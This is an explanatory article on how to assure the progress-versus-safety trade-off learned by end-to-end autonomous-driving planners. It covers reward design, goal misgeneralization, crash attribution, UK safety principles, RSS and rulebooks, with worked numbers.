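# Assuring the objectives of end-to-end learned planners in autonomous driving

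## How a learned driving planner works and what assuring its objective means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on, including watching the road, choosing a path, steering and braking. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades vehicles from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5, where the vehicle needs no human in any traffic situation. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) identifies the important step as Level 3, where automation replaces most of what the driver did. A Level 3 system may still require a human to take over. A Level 4 system does not rely on a human to take over, but it drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions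 its developer designed it for. A robotaxi that serves one part of one city is a typical Level 4 vehicle.

The planner is the part of the automated driving system that picks the path. Any planner has to trade progress against safety, because a car that accepted no risk would stay parked. In older designs, engineers write this trade-off into the software. An end-to-end learned planner is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path, and nobody writes the trade-off down. Assuring its objective means producing evidence that the network's driving strikes the balance its developers and regulators intend. Developers present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

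A good running example is a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Waiting delays the car and going early risks a crash, so the gap the car chooses reveals a lot about how its planner balances delay against crash risk.

### The turn in a modular stack

A modular stack splits the work. Perception finds the oncoming van and measures its speed, prediction estimates whether the van will keep coming or slow down, and the planner scores a few candidate paths with a cost function. A minimal one looks like this:

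$$J(\text{path}) = w_d \cdot \text{delay} + w_r \cdot P(\text{collision})$$

Suppose an engineer sets $w_d = 1$ per second and $w_r = 10{,}000$. Waiting 4 seconds for the van adds 4 penalty points. Going now has a collision probability of 0.001, which adds 10 points, so the car waits. With $w_r = 2{,}000$, going now adds only 2 points, so the car goes. (The numbers are invented, and real cost functions have many more terms.) The difference in behavior comes entirely from a weight that an engineer can look up, argue about and change.

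Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, built a planner of this family with a hard limit on risk in place of a weight. It minimises expected cost subject to

$$P(\text{near collision within the planning horizon}) \le \Delta$$

The team penalized stopping more than turning, to encourage early turns, and chose $\Delta$ by hand. They then ran 1,000 simulated left turns with each of four planners, facing an oncoming car that either drove on or slowed to yield.

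| Planner | Collision-free turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Treats both intentions of the oncoming car as equally likely | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Always assumes the oncoming car will yield | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Turns once the oncoming car brakes past a threshold | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Estimates intention, with $\Delta = 0.1\%$ | 100% | 8.64 s |

Raising $\Delta$ made turns faster but lowered the success rate, until at $\Delta = 1$ the planner behaved like the one that always assumes the other driver will yield. *RADIUS* (2023) reports the same pattern for a different planner over 100 random left-turn scenarios: as the allowed risk rose from 0.01 to 0.50, turns became quicker and collisions more frequent. Developers of modular planners treat this kind of adjustment as a selling point. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an "easy-to-tune framework" that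 was by then running on dozens of Baidu's vehicles.

A risk limit that people can read and adjust still depends on accurate risk estimates. If the prediction module estimates a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 5%, the planner can exceed its limit while calculating that it is within it.

### The turn in an end-to-end planner

At the same junction, an end-to-end planner takes in camera frames and a route command ("turn left") and outputs a path for the next few seconds. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs as one learned policy, with the driving itself as the final objective. No parameter in such a network plays the role of $w_r$ or $\Delta$. Any weighing of delay against risk is spread over millions or billions of parameters, and developers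 can shape it only through the training signal: the demonstrations, losses, rewards and preferences used to train the planner.

Imitation learning is the most common source of that signal. The network sees what a human driver's sensors recorded and learns to output the path $\tau_i$ that the human took, typically by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \lVert \hat\tau_\theta(o_i) - \tau_i \rVert^2$$

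where $o_i$ is the recorded input and $\hat\tau_\theta(o_i)$ the network's path. Neither delay nor risk appears in the formula. An error of one metre that leaves the car short of the junction costs as much as an error of one metre that puts its nose into the oncoming lane. Guan and colleagues use the unprotected turn to show a further problem. A driver there may reasonably wait, creep or proceed, and a network that must output a single path can end up averaging over these options, which at a junction may mean stopping halfway. A cloned planner also drifts. Once it strays from what human drivers do, it reaches situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors compound.

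In reinforcement learning the network drives, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward. Training pushes it towards behaviour with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Here an engineer explicitly sets the numbers for delay and collision. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave +1 for getting through a junction, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Their network took a grid of detected cars as input, not raw sensor data, so it was a learned planner inside a modular system. A reward would work the same way in training an end-to-end planner. The reward is used only during training, and the network drives on the road without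 it.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models start from a network that has already learned from images and text, and add a driving output. 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a Japanese account of an industry summit, describes Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, a recent model with 34 billion parameters that can put the reasons for its manoeuvres into words. Nvidia compresses it to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car. At the left turn, such a model might produce the sentence "the van is fast, so yield" together with a path. The sentence may not reflect the model's objective, and Guan and colleagues list mismatch between explanation and action among the main risks of these systems. The path still comes from imitation, reinforcement learning or both, so we still need to ask what the training signal taught.

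### Designs in between, and who drives with them

Few current systems are a single opaque block. PilotNet, a 2016 network that turned front-camera images directly into steering, is at the opaque end of the range. UniAD, from 2023, trains detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together, so that planning errors also correct the earlier stages. An assessor needs to know whether the readable intermediate outputs are still available when the car is driving. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary losses, which are used only in training, from auxiliary interfaces, such as a list of detected objects, which remain visible while the system drives. Even a visible interface does not prove that the planner relies on it. A jointly trained network can detect a van correctly and still plan from a shortcut, such as the car's own current speed.

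Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, places itself between the two extremes. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model that is trained end to end but also outputs objects, their attributes and road layout in readable form. The same underlying model powers Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic (which grades the driving), and a separate layer on the vehicle checks each path.

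Other companies are now catching up commercially. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has launched its own robotaxi in London, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. Mercedes-Benz has agreed to put Wayve's software into cars within two years, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*. Tesla, which also relies on an end-to-end network, now carries paying customers in a few driverless Cybercabs in Austin. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at one million unsupervised miles, with Waymo some 200 million miles ahead. Bolt, the European ride-hailing company, has picked Nvidia's Alpamayo for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis, but the project will not start until 2027, with data collection in Madrid, according to Lambert (2026) in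 *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxi will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. Nvidia's in-car design runs a classical stack beside the learned one, and an arbitration layer picks between their paths.

### Three trade-offs that can come apart

The intended trade-off is the balance between progress and safety that developers or regulators want. The training signal is what developers optimise. The revealed trade-off is the balance the planner's behaviour shows. These distinctions follow *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which separates the objective designers have in mind, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes what the system does.

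At many junctions, a planner cannot aim for zero risk. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a left turn at 4.5 metres per second with the view of oncoming traffic blocked. In the worst case, the car cannot guarantee its safety once it has committed to the turn, even with an evasive manoeuvre. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable in making a turn.

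The signal can miss that intention by a wide margin. Take the reward that Isele and colleagues used. A second of waiting is five steps and costs 0.05, while a collision in place of a success costs 11. Dividing one by the other, the reward favours going a second earlier whenever that adds less than about 0.45 percentage points of collision risk. Discounting makes it worse. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists the discount factor for this task as 0.99. If it applies at every 0.2-second step, and waiting $k$ steps would remove the risk entirely, the break-even collision probability is

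$$p = \frac{2(1 - 0.99^k)}{11}$$

which for one second ($k = 5$) comes to 0.89%, or roughly one crash per 110 turns. Nobody would sign off on that as a policy for public roads. Isele and colleagues ran these experiments only in simulation, and the reward was good enough to make a network learn, but each of its three numbers looks harmless until someone does the division.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a specified criterion may differ from the human objective without harm, as long as optimising it cannot select unacceptable behaviour. For example, a planner whose reward doubled the penalty for every second might make the same turns on an empty road.

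The revealed trade-off can then differ from the one in the reward signal. On an open left turn across two lanes, Isele and colleagues' best network crossed in 5.40 seconds on average and collided in 0.01% of 10,000 trials. A hand-tuned rule based on time to collision took 7.59 seconds and never collided. The network therefore added about 0.005 percentage points of collision risk for each second it saved, far less than the reward would have allowed. With 30-metre obstructions blocking the view, a network trained on the same reward took 11.7 seconds against the rule's 28.6, and collided in 7.1% of trials. It added about 0.42 percentage points of risk per second saved, some ninety times as much. The comparison is rough, since the second network had a different architecture and faced denser traffic that never braked for it, but the same reward clearly led to different trade-offs between time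 and collision risk. Shah and colleagues make the same point more generally. Their definition of a goal depends on the environment, so a system has no unique revealed objective.

In one experiment, a simulated agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert partner showed the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It moved skilfully but kept losing reward, even though the reward had been correct throughout. A driving planner could go wrong similarly if human drivers in its training data mostly turned left just after the car ahead did. "Go when there is a safe gap" and "go when the car ahead goes" would fit those recordings about equally well, but only the first rule would work behind a reckless driver.

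Different kinds of test reveal different trade-offs. Open-loop testing compares the planner's path with a recording of a human driver. If the driver waited for a van and the planner would have gone, the test measures a deviation of some metres, but the recorded van never reacts. In closed-loop testing, the planner's actions change what happens next, so the van either brakes or hits the car.

### A wrong objective or a wrong reading of the road

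Suppose the car turns into the van's path and they crash. The planner may accept too much risk for the time saved, or it may weigh risk and time sensibly but have wrongly judged that the van was slowing. The crash would look the same to a bystander, but the first fault calls for a different training signal and the second for better perception or prediction. Shah and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal and one that breaks down. When they flipped their agent's view upside down, for example, it got stuck near the edge of the map and pursued no coherent goal.

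Even a large set of measurements can mislead about how much risk a planner accepts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) covers an automated vehicle's unprotected left turns, of which 266 runs ended without a collision and seven with one. On one measure, 92% of the collision-free runs were rated ultra-conservative. The seven collisions are very weak evidence of the vehicle's willingness to take risks, because those runs began at distances of 1.4 to 4.3 metres, which leave a planner few options. Every collision-free run that began with more than 1.64 seconds to collision left a gap of at least 4.2 seconds between the two vehicles.

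A 2022 crash shows how hard the attribution can be. On 3 June, a driverless car from Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, began an unprotected left turn in front of a car doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for right turns and buses. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other car went straight on and struck the Cruise car's rear right side. The police held the other driver mostly at fault. Cruise traced the crash to prediction. It disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrank the ODD, then released an update that it said would have chosen a safer path. It counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. Cruise's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's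 own account, and it leaves open whether the planner's objective should have allowed the turn at all with a speeding car approaching.

The two kinds of fault also interact. Huang and colleagues found that their system sometimes mistook an oncoming car that was driving on for one that was slowing. These mistakes led to wrong turns when the risk limit was loose, but did no damage when it was tight, because the planner waited until it was more certain. An engineer who finds a misread van in the log has therefore found only part of the cause, and should rerun the scene twice, once with the van's motion corrected and once with a stricter limit. Both changes are simple in a modular stack, but a pure end-to-end network has no recorded prediction to correct and no limit to tighten, so the engineer has to change the van's speed or distance in the scene a little at a time and watch when the car goes.

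## Stating the intended trade-off between progress and safety

Suppose an engineer finds that a car turns across oncoming traffic whenever it has at least three seconds to spare. The engineer can't judge whether this is rash or timid until someone has specified what margin the car should leave. Regulators and developers have mostly tried to specify it by comparing the car with a good human driver, setting a target crash rate, using a formula to fix a minimum distance, or ranking rules by importance. All four methods require a further judgement to determine when the car should go.

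### The careful and competent driver

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must draw up a Statement of Safety Principles and have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles are meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that the roads are safer with them than without them.

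The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles that opened on 17 June, lists three standards that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered earlier:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

These standards would lead to different judgments of the same turn. When the Cruise car turned in front of a speeding driver in 2022, the police put most of the blame on the other driver, so the fault-accident standard might clear the car. Under the careful-driver standard, the result would depend on whether a good driver would have noticed the speed and waited. The average-driver standard concerns totals, so it can't be applied to a single turn. Everyone who replied to the Commissions agreed that automated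 vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the Secretary of State. The draft uses the careful and competent driver standard, as does a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving that could take effect in early 2027.

British courts already judge careless and dangerous driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, which opened a year before the draft, describes the two qualities separately. A careful driver is sober and attentive, follows the traffic rules and drives as cautiously as the conditions require. A competent driver has skills such as anticipating what others will do, coping with unfamiliar situations and controlling the car in bad weather. The average driver falls short of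 this standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted and skilled drivers who do not always take care.

The phrase "careful and competent driver" does not specify how long a gap should be. Members of the public who discussed it in six government workshops often found it ambiguous, and they described it in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific definition for automated lane keeping, under which the driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department for Transport suggested that a manufacturer could build a computer model of a careful and competent driver and compare the vehicle with it scenario by scenario. Waymo already uses a similar model internally, based on an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. The reaction time and braking chosen for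 such a model determine much of what a vehicle must do to meet the standard.

The British draft takes the route of describing behaviour. Its ten principles say, in shortened form, that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions
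5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they will operate

Under the tenth, where an assessment relies on data from human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This wording covers data used to judge whether a vehicle travels safely. It does not clearly cover the recordings from which a planner learned to drive, although those affect its behaviour far more.

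### Whether the draft asks the car to get anywhere

None of the ten principles requires the vehicle to make progress, though a few rule out particular kinds of bad stop. Following the Highway Code is one, since the Department for Transport counts repeated stopping in a yellow box at a junction among the infractions that would show a fleet falling below the standard. Behaving predictably presumably excludes braking hard for no visible reason. But a car waiting to turn right across oncoming traffic, the British equivalent of our left turn, could sit through ten good gaps without obviously breaking any principle. Waiting even satisfies the sixth principle, which is to seek to minimise risk to the car's occupants and other road users, unless the wait itself endangers somebody.

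The government weighs safety against early deployment. It decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent" partly because nobody had defined one, and partly because a stricter test would delay the vehicles and the safety benefits it expects from them. In the call for evidence, it had also accepted that automated vehicles may sometimes stop and wait for remote help where a human driver could carry on, provided this does not make road safety worse overall.

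Lower-level assessments may still cover progress. Two British agencies, one responsible for driving tests and one for vehicle approval, have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. British examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation, so an assessor who uses the adapted framework may well grade a car for it too. Even so, it would be odd for a document meant to describe a good driver to omit something that can cause a learner to fail the driving test.

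The draft also omits explainability, roughly the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did. In 2025 the Department for Transport said that explainability helps make it possible to regulate AI safety and is a developing area of research. It expected explainability to help investigators and the regulator of vehicles already in use, and said that requirements might be set elsewhere in the framework. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of the 80 responses to that call, reports that 61% of those who answered the question agreed with the proposed exclusions and 26% disagreed. The question also covered excluding cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring, so the figures do not show how many agreed with excluding explainability alone. Supporters of explainability argued that people need to understand why a vehicle behaved as it did before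 they will trust it, and that ethical oversight and fairness would suffer without explainability.

The exclusion makes sense for a list of behaviours, because an examiner can watch a car turn without knowing why it turned. It is a particular problem for end-to-end planners, because one that has learned to follow the car ahead can pass the same test as one that waits for a safe gap.

The ten safety principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), and the government does not appear to have published its response. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament as a minister that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027. MPs debated driverless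 vehicles on 25 November, and two days later Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the principles as a draft. The IMI, the motor trade's professional body, objects that they contain no competence requirement for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions and objective metrics. The request for metrics is central because the principles contain no numbers.

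### A numerical target

Some people asked the government to set a numerical safety target, such as x% fewer collisions than human drivers or performance equal to the safest y% of them. The Department for Transport declined, arguing that a target would need far more evidence than small British trials can supply in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to find because crash risk varies with the type of road, local data are thin, and some police forces have had trouble collecting theirs. Crash counts are also available only after deployment, too late to help decide whether to allow it.

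The shortage of evidence is easy to underestimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on some set of roads, and the target is half that rate. Over 500,000 miles, a pilot fleet that meets the target would have 0.25 crashes on average and about a 78% chance of having none. A fleet only as safe as the human drivers would have 0.5 crashes on average and about a 61% chance of having none. A clean record is the most likely result in both cases, so it barely helps a regulator tell the two fleets apart.

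Choosing which human drivers to compare a fleet with is also difficult. Comparing it only with careful and competent drivers means removing every human crash that involved drink, distraction or rule-breaking from the benchmark. The Department for Transport warned that this would require subjective judgement and be limited by gaps in the data.

These objections would weaken as fleets grow, but others would remain at any mileage. A single crash rate doesn't measure how risk is distributed, so a fleet could meet its target by having fewer crashes between cars and more with cyclists. The draft's sixth principle addresses this by stating that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A crash rate also doesn't measure delay, so if it were the only requirement, a developer could satisfy it by making the cars drive very slowly everywhere.

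### When the stopped car is the hazard

Waymo reviews twelve criteria before it deploys a new release, and the sixth is "Impeded Progress". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents these criteria as a breakdown of "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safe enough in industry standards and regulation. The paper says that a developer needs both aggregate crash statistics and rules for single events.

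The criterion covers slowings, improper stops, which are temporary, and strandings, which end with someone retrieving the car. Waymo predicts the new release's performance and compares it with target rates, such as the duration of stops relative to the amount of driving. It does this for situations near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and trips that end with the car needing recovery outside a depot. It also estimates how much the stops and slowings add to predicted collisions. The targets depend on the scale of the planned deployment, which is sensible because a city that tolerates one stalled car a day may not tolerate fifty.

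Fast roads get this attention because drivers need much more distance to stop on them. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 123 metres to stop from 30 m/s, about motorway speed, with 48 metres travelled before braking and 75 while braking. From 13 m/s, a typical city speed, the same driver needs about 35 metres. A robotaxi that stops in a live lane as a precaution, because it is uncertain about a plastic bag, may therefore create a worse danger for the people behind it than the one it stopped to avoid.

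Caution causes harm in less direct ways too. Drivers stuck behind a hesitant car may lose patience and overtake into oncoming traffic. The Department for Transport records one respondent's concern that people would drive more aggressively around vehicles that seemed too cautious. A stalled car can block an ambulance, or leave a passenger somewhere unsafe at night. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way London road, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. This is one anecdote from a long-standing sceptic, about a trial with safety drivers on board, but it is a recognisable example of the behaviour that Waymo's criterion is meant to catch.

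Counting stops as a safety matter makes part of the trade-off a comparison between two risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that going now carries a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 and waiting carries a risk of 1 in 50,000 because of the traffic behind. The car should then go even if nobody aboard is in a hurry. This doesn't settle the whole trade-off, because the criterion mostly covers trips that fail and the trouble a car causes other people. It may give almost no weight to an extra minute's wait at an empty junction, which delays only the car's own passenger.

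Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, so an outsider cannot tell how much obstruction Waymo tolerates. They also say that no criterion formally takes priority over the others. If a new release has fewer predicted collisions but more strandings, Waymo's Safety Board weighs the two by judgement. That may be the right way to decide, but the relative weight of collisions and strandings is then set only by the board's decisions.

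### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses mechanics rather than judgement to define safe driving. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another, they calculated the minimum gap the rear car needs to avoid a collision whatever the front car does, within stated limits on braking and acceleration.

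The worst case runs as follows. The front car, at speed $u$, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{max}$. The rear car, at speed $v$, takes $\rho$ seconds to respond and in that time happens to be accelerating at its maximum, $a$. It then brakes at $b_{min}$, the least braking that the rule requires of it. The rear car covers $v\rho + a\rho^2/2$ before it brakes, by which time it is travelling at $v + \rho a$, and then needs $(v+\rho a)^2/(2b_{min})$ to stop. The front car stops in $u^2/(2b_{max})$. The gap has to cover the difference:

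$$d = v\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{u^2}{2b_{max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Checking the end of the manoeuvre is enough, because the 2017 paper shows that the cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{min} = 4$ and $b_{max} = 8$ m/s². Then $d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25$, or about 40 metres. The next table changes one parameter at a time.

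| Setting | Required gap | Gap in seconds at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m | 1.6 |
| Rear car takes 1.6 s to respond | 76.8 m | 3.8 |

The last row uses the response time that courts regard as reasonable for a human driver, according to one reply in the Department for Transport's summary. Few drivers leave nearly four seconds to the car ahead, even among those most of us would call careful and competent. The formula and the human standard can therefore differ widely for the same stretch of road.

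Raising $b_{min}$, the braking that the rear car's developer promises, from 4 to 6 m/s² almost halves the required gap. If every car is 5 metres long and follows at exactly that distance, a lane carries about 2,670 cars an hour instead of about 1,590, which is a large gain in progress. The rule still excludes a collision, but only if the rear car brakes as hard as promised. If the road is wet and it manages only 4 m/s² instead of 6, then in the worst case, starting from a gap of 22 metres, it hits the stationary front car at about 12 m/s (27 mph). Whoever sets $b_{min}$ is therefore deciding how often to accept that a car brakes less hard than promised, although the formula contains no probability.

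The RSS guarantee holds under its assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formally verified safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both share the responsibility for avoiding a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes the result as a "driving utopia" without collisions, provided that everyone on the road follows the rules. Real traffic does not meet that condition, and RSS guarantees less than the phrase suggests. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), the aim is that the car should not cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one. This is close to the fault-accident standard that the Law Commissions considered.

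Working from the worst case is practical because the car need not guess what the driver ahead intends, but it also means the rule considers only safety. RSS sets a minimum gap and no maximum, so a parked car complies with it. When the gap becomes too small, the car must carry out a "proper response", usually braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that such responses can considerably reduce comfort and fuel efficiency. A developer who cares about those as well needs further rules, and has to state which rules take priority when they conflict.

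### Ranked rules and the car that never goes

A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule has a score for how badly a path breaks it. To choose between two paths, the planner finds the highest-priority rule on which their scores differ and takes the path that breaks it less. A simple rulebook might put avoiding collisions first, then obeying traffic law, then comfort, then progress.

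An order of priority is appealing because people can read and dispute it without agreeing on any weights. Lawyers already think somewhat like this. The Highway Code separates what drivers "must" do, which is law, from what they "should" do, which is advice. The Department for Transport adds that it is sometimes right not to follow every rule, for example to let an ambulance pass in an emergency. A rulebook can express that exception by ranking "make way for ambulances" above "stay behind the stop line".

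The standard objection is that a strict ranking can leave the car stuck. In the turn across traffic, suppose that going now has a collision probability of 11 in a million and waiting for the next gap has 10 in a million. Collision avoidance ranks first and the scores differ, so the car waits. It would wait even if going now saved five hours, because the planner considers progress only when the collision scores are equal. If the next gap always looks a little safer than the present one, the car never turns. A car behind a broken-down van also gets stuck if passing the van means crossing a solid line and the rulebook contains no exception. In the cost function of the modular planner described earlier, ranking collision avoidance strictly first amounts to letting the collision weight $w_r$ grow without limit.

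Counting the risk of being hit from behind would get the car moving in some cases, for the reasons behind Waymo's criterion. The more general fix is to treat any collision risk below a threshold, say 20 in a million, as no violation. Both options then tie on the top rule, and progress can decide between them. This works, but the threshold serves the same purpose as the risk limit $\Delta$ that Huang and colleagues set by hand for their left turns, and somebody has to justify the figure. A developer can instead give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked, but then needs another way to choose between paths when the rules conflict, most obviously a set of weights. The objection therefore defeats only strict ranking. Rulebooks remain useful for the many conflicts in which one side plainly matters more, such as when making way for an ambulance means crossing a stop line. But an order of priority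 cannot determine how long the car should wait for a slightly safer gap unless someone also supplies a number.

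## Checking what the training signal rewards

When developers train an end-to-end planner, they set how much weight it gives one outcome relative to another, often without noticing. A reward of +1 for one outcome and −100 for another sets an exchange rate between them. Recordings in which drivers took some gaps and let others pass also set one. Auditing the training signal means working out these exchange rates before a network learns them, and much of this is simple arithmetic.

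### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning. The team studied ten of the papers in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for missing information, and could calculate total rewards for nine.

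| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra points for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The break-even crash rate is higher than people would accept | 9 of 9 failed |
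| Loopholes | The car learns bad behaviour that the reward pays for | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Researchers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
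| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, step length or similar details | 9 of 10 failed |

Shaping supplements a reward for what the car achieves with hints about how to drive. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded a racing car for keeping to the middle of the track, and the car stayed there even when a better line was available. The standard way to give hints safely is to assign every state a potential $\Phi$ and add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, the bonuses along a trip add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every trip ends at a potential of zero, the total is the same however the car drives, so the hint speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. A plain reward for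 each metre travelled lacks this property, because a car that crashes halfway keeps the reward it has earned.

Knox and colleagues found that seven of the nine rewards fail the second check because they give a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space. One of them, for a planner called CIRL, added the car's speed in km/h to the total every tenth of a second and subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, so a car travelling at 60 km/h makes up the deduction in a fifth of a second.

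This reward still gives the car a strong incentive to avoid crashes. By the same calculation, finishing a one-kilometre trip earns 36,000 points, while crashing halfway earns 16,900. The fault matters most when the car should not go at all because it cannot get through safely, as in thick fog.

### How many kilometres a crash is worth

The third check converts a reward into a crash rate that people can judge. If the reward is +1 per kilometre and −100 per collision, the break-even rate is one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes every 150 km gains 150 points and loses 100 for each crash. Its net 50 points put it above a parked car, which scores zero.

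For a reward with more terms, Knox and colleagues find the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying put have the same expected total:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

They then convert $p$ into distance, counting a failed trip as half a trip:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, had the strictest reward in the survey. It deducted 1 point per second, a little for each change of speed, and $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. On a 40-metre trip, success scores about −31, standing still until a two-minute limit scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (The paper gives −515.71 for the crash, which appears to be a slip, since its final result matches the −2,342 figure.) The break-even $p$ is 0.962,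 or about 25 successful trips for each crash, which is 1.02 km per crash.

| Reward or driver | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues' junction reward, break-even | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive reward, break-even | 1.02 |
| +1 per km and −100 per crash, break-even | 100 |
| Drunk American driver aged 16–17, rough estimate | about 2,000 |
| American drivers aged 16–17 | about 75,000 |

The two human figures are derived from ratios that Knox and colleagues report. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward, and they assume that drinking multiplies crash risk by 37. The human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, so they leave out many minor bumps, but this can hardly explain a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. The simple reward would need a penalty of around 75,000 to set a standard as strict as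 the teenage average.

The answer also depends on settings that few people would consider safety parameters. If LeTS-Drive's time limit were one minute, a car that stood still would lose 60 points rather than 120, and the break-even distance would rise from about 1 km per crash to about 3.2 km. An auditor therefore needs to know the time limit as well as the reward, which is a good reason for the eighth check.

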